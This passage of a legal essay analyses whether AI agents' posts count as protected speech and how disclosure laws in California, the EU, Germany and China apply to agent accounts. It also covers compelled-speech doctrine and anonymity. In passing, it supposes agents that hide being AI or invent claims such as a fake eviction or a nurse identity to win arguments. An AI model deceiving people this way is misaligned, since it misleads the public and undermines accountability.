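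The objection shows that the argument does not cover all AI-written text. The secretary means what he posts once he has read and approved it, just as people who sign a petition mean what it says even if someone else wrote it. The argument applies better to the campaigner's agent, since nobody reads its posts before they appear. Even so, by running it she means that people should support the rent cap. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough or whether a person has to mean the particular sentence.

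### The human contribution test

Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, proposes an intermediate answer in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Her human contribution test would protect machine output as speech only to the extent that a person made its expressive choices.

Crawford borrows the test from copyright law. Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that only a human can be an author. Crawford imagines Thaler telling the system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaving it to choose the targets, words and images. If a state banned such campaigning and Thaler sued, she argues, the court should again ask what a person contributed.

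The first factor is how much the person contributed creatively, and in what way. It goes back to a case about an 1882 photograph of Oscar Wilde. A printing company that had copied the picture argued that it had no author because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court ruled for the photographer, who had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and accessories. Only describing what a work should look like is not enough to make someone its author.

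The second factor is how predictably the result follows from the person's choices. A digital paintbrush paints where the user moves it, while an image generator can produce a different picture each time from the same prompt. The user of an image generator therefore controls much less of the outcome.

Crawford applies the test to four examples.

| Example | Result |
|---|---|
| A journalist writes an opinion piece and has AI tighten the prose | Passes |
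| An artist tries hundreds of prompts, then selects and arranges the results | Only the selection and arrangement pass |
| A campaign worker has a swarm of agents write and post thousands of messages | Fails |
| A partisan site that poses as local news publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with token review | Presumed to fail, unless the reviewers made real editorial choices |

Presumptions determine which side has the burden of proof. In a borderline case, people can produce chat logs, drafts or successive prompts to show that they contributed. The other side must then prove that their role was too remote or a pretence. The presumption favours the other side when output appears faster than anyone could oversee it, or follows from a general command alone. An operator could overcome that presumption by showing that the system follows detailed criteria and that someone checks the results.

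Output that fails the test does not become illegal. It only loses constitutional protection if a legislature decides to restrict it.

### The test applied to the four degrees of involvement

The tenant's post passes easily, because she wrote it and the AI corrected only the grammar.

The secretary's case is harder. He asked for a reply and got wording he could not have predicted, so under copyright rules he isn't its author. But he did choose which drafts to post, and the test protects that kind of selection. Treating the wording and the selection separately makes sense in copyright, because other people may copy one of the artist's pictures but not the whole arrangement. It doesn't work for free speech, because a law that bans the secretary's post also bans his choice to publish it.

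This points to a wider problem with using copyright as a model. Copyright rewards people for creating something original, but people often speak in words someone else wrote, as when they share an article or carry a printed placard. The leafleter in *Martin v. Struthers* did not have to show she had written the leaflets. A secretary who reads a draft, agrees with it and posts it seems to be speaking in the same way. If he approves 200 drafts a day unread, he looks more like the fake local news site, but the test doesn't specify how much reading is enough.

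The campaigner as described fails Crawford's predictability test, since she set only a goal and checks on her agent once a week. If she instead gave it a five-page brief with her arguments, her figures and a list of claims to avoid, and read a sample of its posts every Friday, the message would be predictable even though the wording wouldn't. Crawford doesn't make clear which of the two has to be predictable. Copyright protects wording rather than ideas, so it makes sense to test the wording there, but in free speech law the message matters at least as much. The answer could also change with the technology, because a model that follows instructions more closely would produce more predictable posts from the same brief.

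For the unattributed agent, the operator has the evidence, and nobody can find the operator. The operator may have dictated the accusation against the landlord word for word, but the logs that would prove it might also reveal who the operator is. People have some right to speak anonymously, so a court could not simply treat the operator's silence as an admission that they didn't dictate it. The pace of posting doesn't settle the question either, because a human could oversee a single accusation. The test therefore leaves it unclear who would have to prove what.

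Barthold calls any rule of this kind unworkable, and the cases between the extremes partly support him. But his own rule, which protects a post if a human made any choice in the chain that led to it, avoids hard cases only by protecting almost everything, including thousands of posts from agents whose operators have forgotten them. A test that gives clear answers at both extremes may still be better, provided it treats people who read and adopt a text as its speakers.

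### Corporations, human speakers and laws that single out AI

Companies have free speech rights although they are not human, which raises the question of why AI systems should not. Crawford replies that a company carries the expression of its shareholders, directors and officers, while a swarm of agents does not. Barrett likewise wrote in *Moody* that corporations have these rights because they consist of people who have them. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court instead based corporate speech rights on the value of the speech to public debate. That reasoning supports the rights of people who read AI output, but not rights for the AI itself, which few people defend. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy that chatbot users have significant speech interests, but she has also said that "Robots don't have First Amendment rights". A company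 or tenants' association that operates an agent can rely on its own rights and doesn't need the comparison between companies and AI.

It is harder to say whether listeners' rights require a human speaker. Barthold told the same panel that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who is dead and has no constitutional rights. His example shows that the speaker needs no rights, but Aristotle was a person with something to say, as were the people who wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*. Crawford cites a court that refused to recognise a right to listen to captive macaques. She also relies on *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected a general right to sue over other people's censorship. But *Murthy* is more about who can sue than about what the First Amendment protects, and someone who follows the campaigner's agent for its weekly rent figures could say exactly what a ban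 would take away. The precedents don't settle the matter, but the purpose of the right favours the follower, because she can use accurate figures to decide how to vote whether or not a person typed them.

Defenders of AI speech also worry about what governments would do if AI output had no protection. EFF warns that a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) might prevent this, because the Supreme Court held that a government may not single out disfavoured views even within a category of speech it is free to ban. But Crawford argues that output without a human contribution isn't speech in the constitutional sense at all, so it is uncertain whether that case would help. Her proposal would be safer if it explicitly kept the ban on viewpoint discrimination.

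A law that applies only to AI agents may also discriminate by speaker. Mei (2026) explains in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on prescription records in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) because it burdened particular content and speakers. Mei concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, although she thinks the doctrine has drifted from its democratic purposes. On this view, a law that let the tenant post about an election but silenced the campaigner's agent would be suspect.

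One reply is that such a law restricts a method rather than a speaker. In 1949 the Supreme Court upheld a city's limits on loud sound trucks, which applied whatever the message. Barthold warns against this reply because a government that cannot censor a newspaper cannot get around that limit by taxing its ink and paper. A second reply is that not every distinction between speakers triggers strict scrutiny. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Court said that strict scrutiny applies when the distinction reflects a preference for what the favoured speakers have to say.

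A posting cap for agents is an account rule, and it doesn't reflect a preference about content if its purpose is to stop agents from flooding platforms. It could survive even if agents' posts are fully protected speech, provided the state has evidence of the problem and sets a reasonable limit. A ban on agents' election posts is a content rule, and it would probably survive only if the courts decide that the posts are not speech.

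### The human rights approach

Many other countries begin from human rights treaties. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart them. Both treaties bind states, so neither gives a suspended user a direct claim against a platform such as X.

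Both treaties also allow restrictions that have a basis in law, serve one of the aims the treaty lists, such as protecting the rights of others, and are necessary for that aim. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, courts weigh the harm it prevents against the expression it limits, and they can consider how much a human was involved. A court could give considerable weight to the secretary's interest in posting a draft he has read, and less to the campaigner's interest in a post she has never seen, without first deciding whether either post counts as speech.

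The agent could not bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears applications from people, groups and private organisations. Its operator could, and perhaps its readers could too. But in *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the court described the right to receive information as a protection against governments that block what others wish, or may be willing, to tell someone. The campaigner is willing in that sense, even if she hasn't read the post. When nobody can find the operator, it is unclear whose willingness would count. Marco Bassini's 2025 article addresses the broader question of whether constitutional guarantees of free expression cover AI output that has no human speaker.

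American and European courts would probably differ most over elections. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European court voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. It accepted that the ban helped stop wealthy groups from distorting public debate. *Moody*, by contrast, rules out laws that try to correct the balance of opinion in platforms' feeds. A European state could defend a ban on election campaigning by agents on similar grounds, especially if the campaigner could still post about the rent cap herself. But it would need to show that agents distort public debate, and there is little evidence so far that they have changed opinion on a large scale.

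## What disclosure laws require

Laws aimed at AI speakers have so far mostly required disclosure. An agent may post whatever a person may post, but someone must tell the audience that they are dealing with an AI or that an AI wrote the text. Depending on the law, that duty falls on the operator, the company that built the agent, or the platform. In some places, an agent can legally argue about politics for weeks without disclosing anything.

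### California's bot law of 2018

California's bot law, SB 1001, has applied since July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". A "person" can be a company or an association but not software, so only the people or organizations behind a bot can break the law.

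The law doesn't require every bot to identify itself. It prohibits one kind of fraud, whose wording Micheli (2023) quotes in *California’s Regulation of Bots*. A prosecutor would have to show four things:

1. Someone used a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
2. They intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. They did this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
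4. Their aim was to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is safe.

The third element narrows the law a great deal, because the deception must concern what the message says as well as whether the account is a bot. A bot that poses as a furniture lover but quotes a shop's correct prices has arguably deceived people only about itself.

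Agents also complicate the second element, intent to mislead. When a scripted bot claimed to be a nurse, a person had written that claim. The campaigner's agent could make up the same claim on its own to win an argument about rents, and she might not find out until a week later. She would not have intended to mislead anyone, and the agent isn't a person who can break the law.

The definition of a bot also leaves room for evasion. Soon after the law passed, ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, pointed out that the meaning of "substantially all" was unclear. If the campaigner wrote every fourth post herself, she could argue that the account was no longer a bot. The same article noted that the law sets no penalty. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) reports that platforms have no duties under the law because it exempts their service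 providers.

### AB 410 and the customer service law

Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025. As amended that April, the bill (California Legislature, *Bots*, 2025) would have kept the 2018 ban and added three requirements for anyone who uses a bot to "autonomously communicate" with others. The bot would have had to disclose that it was a bot when it first contacted a person, answer truthfully if anyone asked, and never try to mislead people about it. This duty to disclose would have applied whatever the subject or the operator's intent.

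The bill also widened the definition of a bot to include accounts and applications whose output comes from generative AI, if a reasonable person could mistake them for human. That condition exempted cartoon characters in video games.

*Bots* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains how the bill came to target operators. An earlier version placed the duties on the bot itself. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, worried that other wording in the bill might imply that AI bots were legal persons, and Wilson agreed to put liability on the people who operate them.

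Wilson also agreed to exempt bots under some form of human oversight, which is why the bill includes the word "autonomously". The committee compared this with an earlier California bill under which AI-written messages to patients need no notice if a licensed professional has read them. The secretary of the tenants' association, who reads each draft before posting it, would therefore have been exempt. The bill didn't define "autonomously", so it is less clear whether he would still have been exempt once he started approving 200 drafts a day unread.

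The Attorney General and local prosecutors could have sought court orders and a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Because the bot had to make a disclosure to each person it contacted, an operator whose agent argued with 300 people without disclosure might have owed $300,000.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025. LegiScan's *Bots* (2025) shows that the bill then cleared one Senate committee without opposition, but the appropriations committee held it on 29 August, so the full Senate never voted on it.

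California has since enacted a much narrower law, AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. It applies only to customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), such a business may not present its chatbot as a human, and it must disclose what the chatbot is if a reasonable customer would probably be misled. It must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes, or offer them an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law gives customers no right to sue. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that the disclosure duty takes effect in 2027.

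California is also among the 12 states with laws on companion chatbots, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. These laws commonly require the provider to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and they apply to systems that hold ongoing conversations with their users. An agent that argues with strangers on somebody else's platform isn't customer service and will rarely count as a companion.

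### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider is usually the company behind a finished product, and it may have bought the underlying model from someone else. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, so an agent's operator will normally be its deployer.

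| Duty | Who owes it | Main exception or lighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | The AI is obvious |
| Mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing, such as grammar correction |
| Visibly label deepfakes | Deployer | A less intrusive notice for evident art, fiction or satire |
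| Visibly label AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

(Article 50 also covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which have little to do with posting.)

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, set out how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

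Two exclusions are important for agents. People who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity" have none of the deployer's duties. The Commission treats an activity as professional if someone regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a business or occupation. A platform that only hosts what others post is also excluded, because it is neither provider nor deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels and help people recognise AI content, but Article 50 doesn't require them to. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, puts most of its duties on platforms.

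Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, which can also act without a complaint.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. They got no extra time to start telling people when they were dealing with AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act and the guidelines, says marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Only software can see the marks, so even one that meets these standards doesn't help someone reading a post.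 A missing mark also doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since people can strip marks out and ordinary processing can degrade them, according to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026).

### What the guidelines require of agents

The European Commission lists "AI bots on social networks" among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. It counts an exchange as an interaction even if the AI starts it and even if it consists of one message and one reply. An agent that emails a stranger to offer its services is therefore covered.

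Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact. When they can't, they have to build and instruct it to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The agent must also say so when someone asks what it is.

The Commission requires an agent to disclose the person it is acting for as well as the fact that it is an AI. This seems to go beyond the Act, because Article 50 mentions only the second disclosure. The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. That is a sensible aim, but a court could decide that the article's wording doesn't support the requirement. If the requirement stands, it treats agents and people very differently, because the campaigner may post about rents under a pseudonym but her agent would have to tell people whom it works for.

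It would also be awkward for iLands, because an agent that says only that it is an AI looking for work identifies neither the user who created it nor the company that required it to support itself.

The notice must reach each person no later than their first interaction with the agent. For an email, the Commission suggests a label at the top. A sentence in the terms and conditions, invisible metadata, or the word "assistant" is not enough. People must also be able to see the notice under normal conditions. A label that appears only on an agent's profile page may fail this requirement, because someone who reads the agent's reply in a thread has no particular reason to open the profile.

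The exception for obvious AI applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. The Commission says that people who know chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise them. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies. The case for exempting an agent is stronger on Moltbook, where visitors expected every account to be an agent, than on Facebook, but it may still fail because children can read the site.

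The Act may also exempt researchers, because it excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, a team testing whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human doesn't have to disclose the AI. The Zurich researchers who posted as invented people on Reddit could have made a similar argument, although the exclusion doesn't override research ethics or data protection law.

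### AI-written text about public matters

The deployer's duty to label text is the part of Article 50 most relevant to political posting. It applies only to text that is available to a fairly large, indefinite number of readers and aims to inform them about something that merits public debate. The European Commission includes opinions as well as facts, and lists politics first among its examples of public matters. Very short texts that communicate no real knowledge or opinion are excluded. This exclusion might apply to "Cap rents now!" but would not apply to three paragraphs on why a cap would reduce evictions.

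An exception applies if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject and check at least the facts, not just the spelling. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. If an AI changes the substance after the review, the exception no longer applies. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) advises organisations that rely on the exception to document how they review text and who is responsible.

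The secretary can meet this standard, but only with some effort. When he replies under his own name with drafts he has properly read, his readers are dealing with him and not with an AI, so no notice about the interaction is required. But his posts still inform the public about rents, and the association can't claim the personal-use exclusion, which applies only to individuals acting for themselves. It would have to label the posts or make sure that he checks the figures in each draft and that readers can see who is responsible. If he published 200 unread drafts a day, he would satisfy neither condition, even if he clicked "publish" on each one himself.

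The tenant who has an AI correct her grammar has no disclosure duty under Article 50, because she is posting about her own landlord in a private capacity and the correction counts as standard editing.

### Germany and China

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty has a rule that fits agent accounts much better, although the states agreed on the treaty in April 2020, according to MA HSH's *Medienstaatsvertrag* (2022). Section 18(3), printed in Gesetze Bayern's *MStV*, applies when a computer program automatically creates posts or messages for a social media account that appears to be meant for a person's use. Whoever offers the content must state legibly, beside or before each post, that a program controlling the account created and sent it.

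The paragraph applies to any account that looks human but is run by a program. It doesn't mention AI, so an account run by a script has to carry the notice too. It also sets no condition about intent, sales or elections. The rule wouldn't cover the secretary's account, because he sends each post himself. It probably wouldn't cover an account called "RentBot" with a robot for a picture either, because nobody would take it for a person's.

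China starts from the content. Its labelling rule for AI-generated material took effect on 1 September 2025, and Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* names the four government bodies that issued it, led by the country's internet regulator. The rule gives duties to everyone along the way:

- The service that generates the content adds hidden labels to the file's data, and in many cases visible ones too. A user can ask it to omit the visible label but then becomes responsible for labelling.
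- A user who posts AI-generated content has to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool.
- The platform checks for hidden labels and must show a notice if it finds one. If it finds only other signs of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI content.

This differs from Article 50 mainly in the platform's role. It is less useful for text than for pictures, because words that an agent types into a post don't carry a hidden label as a file can. For such text, the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detector.

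Two newer Chinese documents add little for an account like the campaigner's. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes them as important because they treat agents as a subject of regulation in their own right, but they are a policy framework, not a disclosure law. Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July, cover companionship and emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

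### One silent agent under each law

Suppose the campaigner is an unpaid volunteer and the rent cap is on the ballot. Her agent runs on OpenClaw and a commercial model. It uses an ordinary human name, posts political opinions and answers people who reply. It never says that it is an AI, but it tells no other lies. For each law, assume that she and her readers are in the place where it applies.

| Law | Who breaks it | What would change the answer |
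|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 law | Probably nobody | She told the agent to tell voters an invented story about being evicted |
| California, had AB 410 passed | The campaigner | She read and approved each post |
| EU, Article 50 | The agent's provider, if it has one | A campaign paid her, in which case the deployer would break it too |
| Germany's media treaty | The campaigner | The account was plainly a bot's |
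| China's labelling rule | The campaigner | She declared the posts as AI-generated |

Under California's law, the agent is probably a bot, and the campaigner is certainly trying to influence a vote. The account's human name is some evidence that she meant to mislead people about what it was. But if the opinions are sincere and the figures correct, it is hard to say how she deceived anyone about the content. A prosecutor could argue that a political opinion implicitly includes the claim that some voter holds it. That reading is possible but stretches the law's wording, and the campaigner does hold the opinion.

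The invented eviction would supply the missing element, but the answer still depends on who decides about the cap. If the city council decides, not the voters, there is no election to influence, and the 2018 law permits the agent to invent evictions. AB 410 would have closed this gap and the one about intent.

In the EU, it is hard to tell who counts as the provider. The company behind the model can argue that Article 50 applies to AI systems and not to models on their own. OpenClaw's makers can't rely on their software being free, because the Act exempts no open-source system from this article. They may still be exempt, because the European Commission exempts open-source components that aren't AI systems in themselves, and OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a model. That leaves the campaigner, who put the parts together and switched the agent on. The Commission treats an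 organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. If the same applies to a volunteer with a laptop, she would owe the provider's duties, which have no exclusion for personal use, even though personal use would exempt her from the deployer's lighter ones. The guidelines don't address this odd result.

A hosted agent is simpler, because the company that sells it under its own name is the provider. But if that company's agent discloses itself by default, the campaigner could instruct it to stop. As a deployer, she has no duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, since Article 50 gives that duty only to providers. As a volunteer, she probably doesn't have to label the text either. The Commission's examples of excluded personal use include a private individual who posts deepfakes on social media, which is hard to distinguish from a private individual whose agent posts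 opinions. A regulator could still argue that the company should have built a notice that users can't switch off. If that argument fails, nobody has broken Article 50, even though the campaigner deliberately hid the AI from everyone it talked to.

If a party or a tenants' association paid the operator to run the agent, the text would need a label, because nobody reviewed it before it appeared. So the EU's visible labelling duty depends on whether the operator is a professional, which makes no difference to the people reading the posts.

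The case is clearest under German law, because a program runs an account that looks like a person's and the posts don't disclose it. Chinese law is nearly as clear. The volunteer breaks the labelling rule by not declaring the posts, and her volunteer status doesn't excuse her. The labelling rule doesn't determine whether a Chinese platform would leave political posts up at all.

The table would change little if the campaigner were anonymous. Germany and China would still place the duty on whoever ran the account, but the authorities could not enforce it without knowing who that was. Of these rules, only the Commission's requirement that an agent disclose whom it works for directly addresses this problem, and an operator who wants to stay hidden has good reason not to include that requirement in the agent's instructions.

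## Whether labels can be compelled, and whether they work

Of the laws compared so far, Germany's deals most directly with a silent agent like the campaigner's. If an American state copied it, operators could challenge the law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. Even a label that survived the challenge might disappoint its supporters, because the best evidence so far suggests that readers learn from a label that the speaker is an AI, which they would otherwise have to guess, but find its argument about as persuasive as they would without the label.

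### When the government may require a statement

"Compelled speech" is a statement that the government forces someone to make. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. A law that compels speech dictates its content, so courts usually start from strict scrutiny, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

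Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Courts usually apply the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny named after a 1980 case. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

A more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this test.

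The Court limited the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required some clinics that oppose abortion to tell patients about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic. It also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose their status, partly because a short advertisement might have had to carry 29 words in up to 13 languages. A label that says "AI agent" is much less of a burden, though a paragraph about the operator and the model could crowd out a short post.

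Courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit let a city require phone shops to warn customers about radiation, while courts struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. A label saying "This is an AI" should be legally safer than either warning, since it usually states a plain fact that the operator knows.

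A March 2026 ruling shows that courts might not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test even when a law requires only factual disclosures about AI. Elon Musk's xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the law requires more than necessary. xAI has appealed.

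### A shop's chatbot

A law that requires a shop's chatbot to say it is an AI has the best chance in court. The shop is trying to sell something, the statement is factual, and a customer who thinks a person is giving advice may trust the advice for the wrong reason. Even a judge who would limit *Zauderer* to misleading commercial speech could accept this disclosure, which addresses deception much more directly than a summary of training data does.

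Critics of wider labelling laws mostly accept this case. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019), one of the first detailed studies of bot disclosure under the First Amendment, compares it with the federal rule that influencers must disclose when a company pays them to endorse a product. The free speech group FIRE, in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, also accepts that the government may require factual disclosures to prevent consumer deception.

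Companion chatbots are a less clear case, because a conversation about someone's bad day doesn't propose a sale even if the user pays for a subscription. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* criticises a group of chatbot measures that includes New York's duty to remind users that they are talking to an AI.

### A political agent

The campaigner is not selling anything, so neither of the easier tests applies. If her agent's posts count as her speech, a law that makes her label them will probably face strict scrutiny. Courts readily accept that protecting elections is a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether the law is narrow enough.

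Someone who challenges a law requiring bots to be labeled could lose. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring certain broadcast election advertisements to identify who is responsible for them, because voters benefit from knowing. A state could argue that voters also benefit from knowing that a program is talking to them. Lamo and Calo think a rule confined to electioneering could be justified, but that a state would need another reason to label bots in other political debate.

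Two recent rulings on election deepfakes show how demanding courts can be. Montana's law covered advertisements that used AI-generated content to depict a candidate or party with the intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the law required campaigns to include a disclaimer in such advertisements within 60 days of an election. Three candidates complained after a political committee mailed flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns.

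On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. She held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). The state's regulator had planned to dismiss the complaints, telling reporters that the flyers were satire and needed no disclaimer (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). Watters held that the planned dismissal didn't end the case. Her order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs, who could run their planned general election advertisements (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

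A federal court in California had reached a similar result in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). It agreed that the state had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, but struck down the law because less restrictive means were available. Coleman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, FIRE's testimony to Kentucky legislators, notes that the court struck down the law's disclosure requirements as well as its restrictions.

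These rulings make a political labelling law harder to defend, but they don't establish that a court would strike it down. The Montana law applied to advertisements that hurt a candidate. A label for agent accounts would depend on who runs the account, not on what the account says, so it would apply equally to praise and attacks.

The difficulty is deciding which agents to cover. Lamo and Calo point out that a state might defend a label for all bots as a rule about the manner of speech, like a limit on noise. Such a rule has to ignore subject matter, so it would also cover poetry bots and jokes, which the state has no good reason to label. The state has better reasons to cover only sales and elections, but that law would single out subjects and so face a harder legal test. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on California's 2018 bot law, suggests expanding the commercial part so that the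 law doesn't appear to target politics. That might save the statute, but it wouldn't address the case of a volunteer who campaigns for a rent cap.

### A person who used AI to write

The case is weakest for requiring people to disclose any use of AI in their own posts. If a tenant uses AI to correct the grammar in a complaint about her landlord, readers who think a tenant wrote it are right, and a label might lead them to doubt the complaint for no good reason. FIRE makes this objection to bills that would require disclosures on most AI-generated media regardless of content, and adds that such bills don't target a specific problem.

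The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* gives another example, disabled people who dictate their posts. A careless definition of automation could require them to label their speech as a bot's. A court would probably strike down a law this broad, and a legislature could avoid most of the problem by exempting text that a person has written or has read and adopted. The secretary would then need no label for the drafts he reads, but would need one if he published 200 a day unread.

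### Notices that platforms must display

A state might bypass operators and require platforms to label suspected agents, as China's rule does for suspected AI content. That would compel the platforms' speech. Calvert (2026) reports in *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* that the federal judge in *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025) blocked a Colorado law because it would probably fail strict scrutiny. The law required social media companies to show minors notices about the alleged health effects of their services. A "suspected AI" label is less contentious than a health warning, but a platform would still have to publish an accusation against its own user that it might not believe.

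X and Reddit can require labels under their own rules without raising any of these issues. A state that wants labels on political agents may therefore have more success persuading platforms to require them than legislating, provided it doesn't threaten the platforms.

### Whether a label threatens anonymity

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. The state fined her because some of them didn't carry her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law and held that the First Amendment protects anonymous political leaflets. The campaigner is in a similar position, since she is also trying to influence a local vote and may not want her landlord to know.

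Supporters of labels can fairly reply that "this is an AI" reveals nobody's name. The Knight essay criticizes broad labelling laws but concedes this. *McIntyre* would be a much greater obstacle to the European Commission's view that an agent must also disclose the person it acts for, because that is close to what Ohio demanded.

Lamo and Calo's objection concerns enforcement. It runs roughly as follows.

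1. To enforce a labelling law, officials have to investigate accounts that carry no label.
2. Some of those accounts belong to people, because outsiders can't reliably tell an agent from a person.
3. A person under suspicion can clear herself only by showing who she is. *Objection: someone could build a way to prove that an account has a human owner without naming them.*
4. So a labelling law exposes some anonymous people even though the label names nobody.

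Lamo and Calo imagine an account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician who is up for re-election. The politician reports it as an unlabelled bot. A prosecutor who takes up the complaint has to find out who runs the account, and if that person is an ordinary critic, the investigation has unmasked her even though she broke no law. Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019 that a person might prove she was human by holding a conversation, but that test no longer works.

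The objection to the third premise is promising, but a technical fix isn't enough. Lamo and Calo note that a prosecutor doesn't have to accept a platform's word that an account is run by a human. The law would have to specify what proof is sufficient and forbid officials to ask for more. They also suggest penalties for people who falsely report someone as a bot to silence them.

Legislators can make the problem worse by involving platforms. According to the Knight essay, an early version of California's bot law would have given platforms 72 hours after a user's report to decide whether an account was a bot, but the state dropped this requirement. Platforms that face legal penalties tend to give in to complaints, so anyone who disliked a speaker could have used reports against them.

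Lamo and Calo also worry that labels make agents easy to block. If a state requires the campaigner to label her agent, the agent may lose its account on any platform that bans bots, and a foreign government could use the same labels to filter out criticism. The risk is real, but a reader who mutes every labelled agent is doing nothing wrong. A law could reasonably help readers do that while barring officials from using the labels to decide which posts people may see.

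### What an AI label does to an argument

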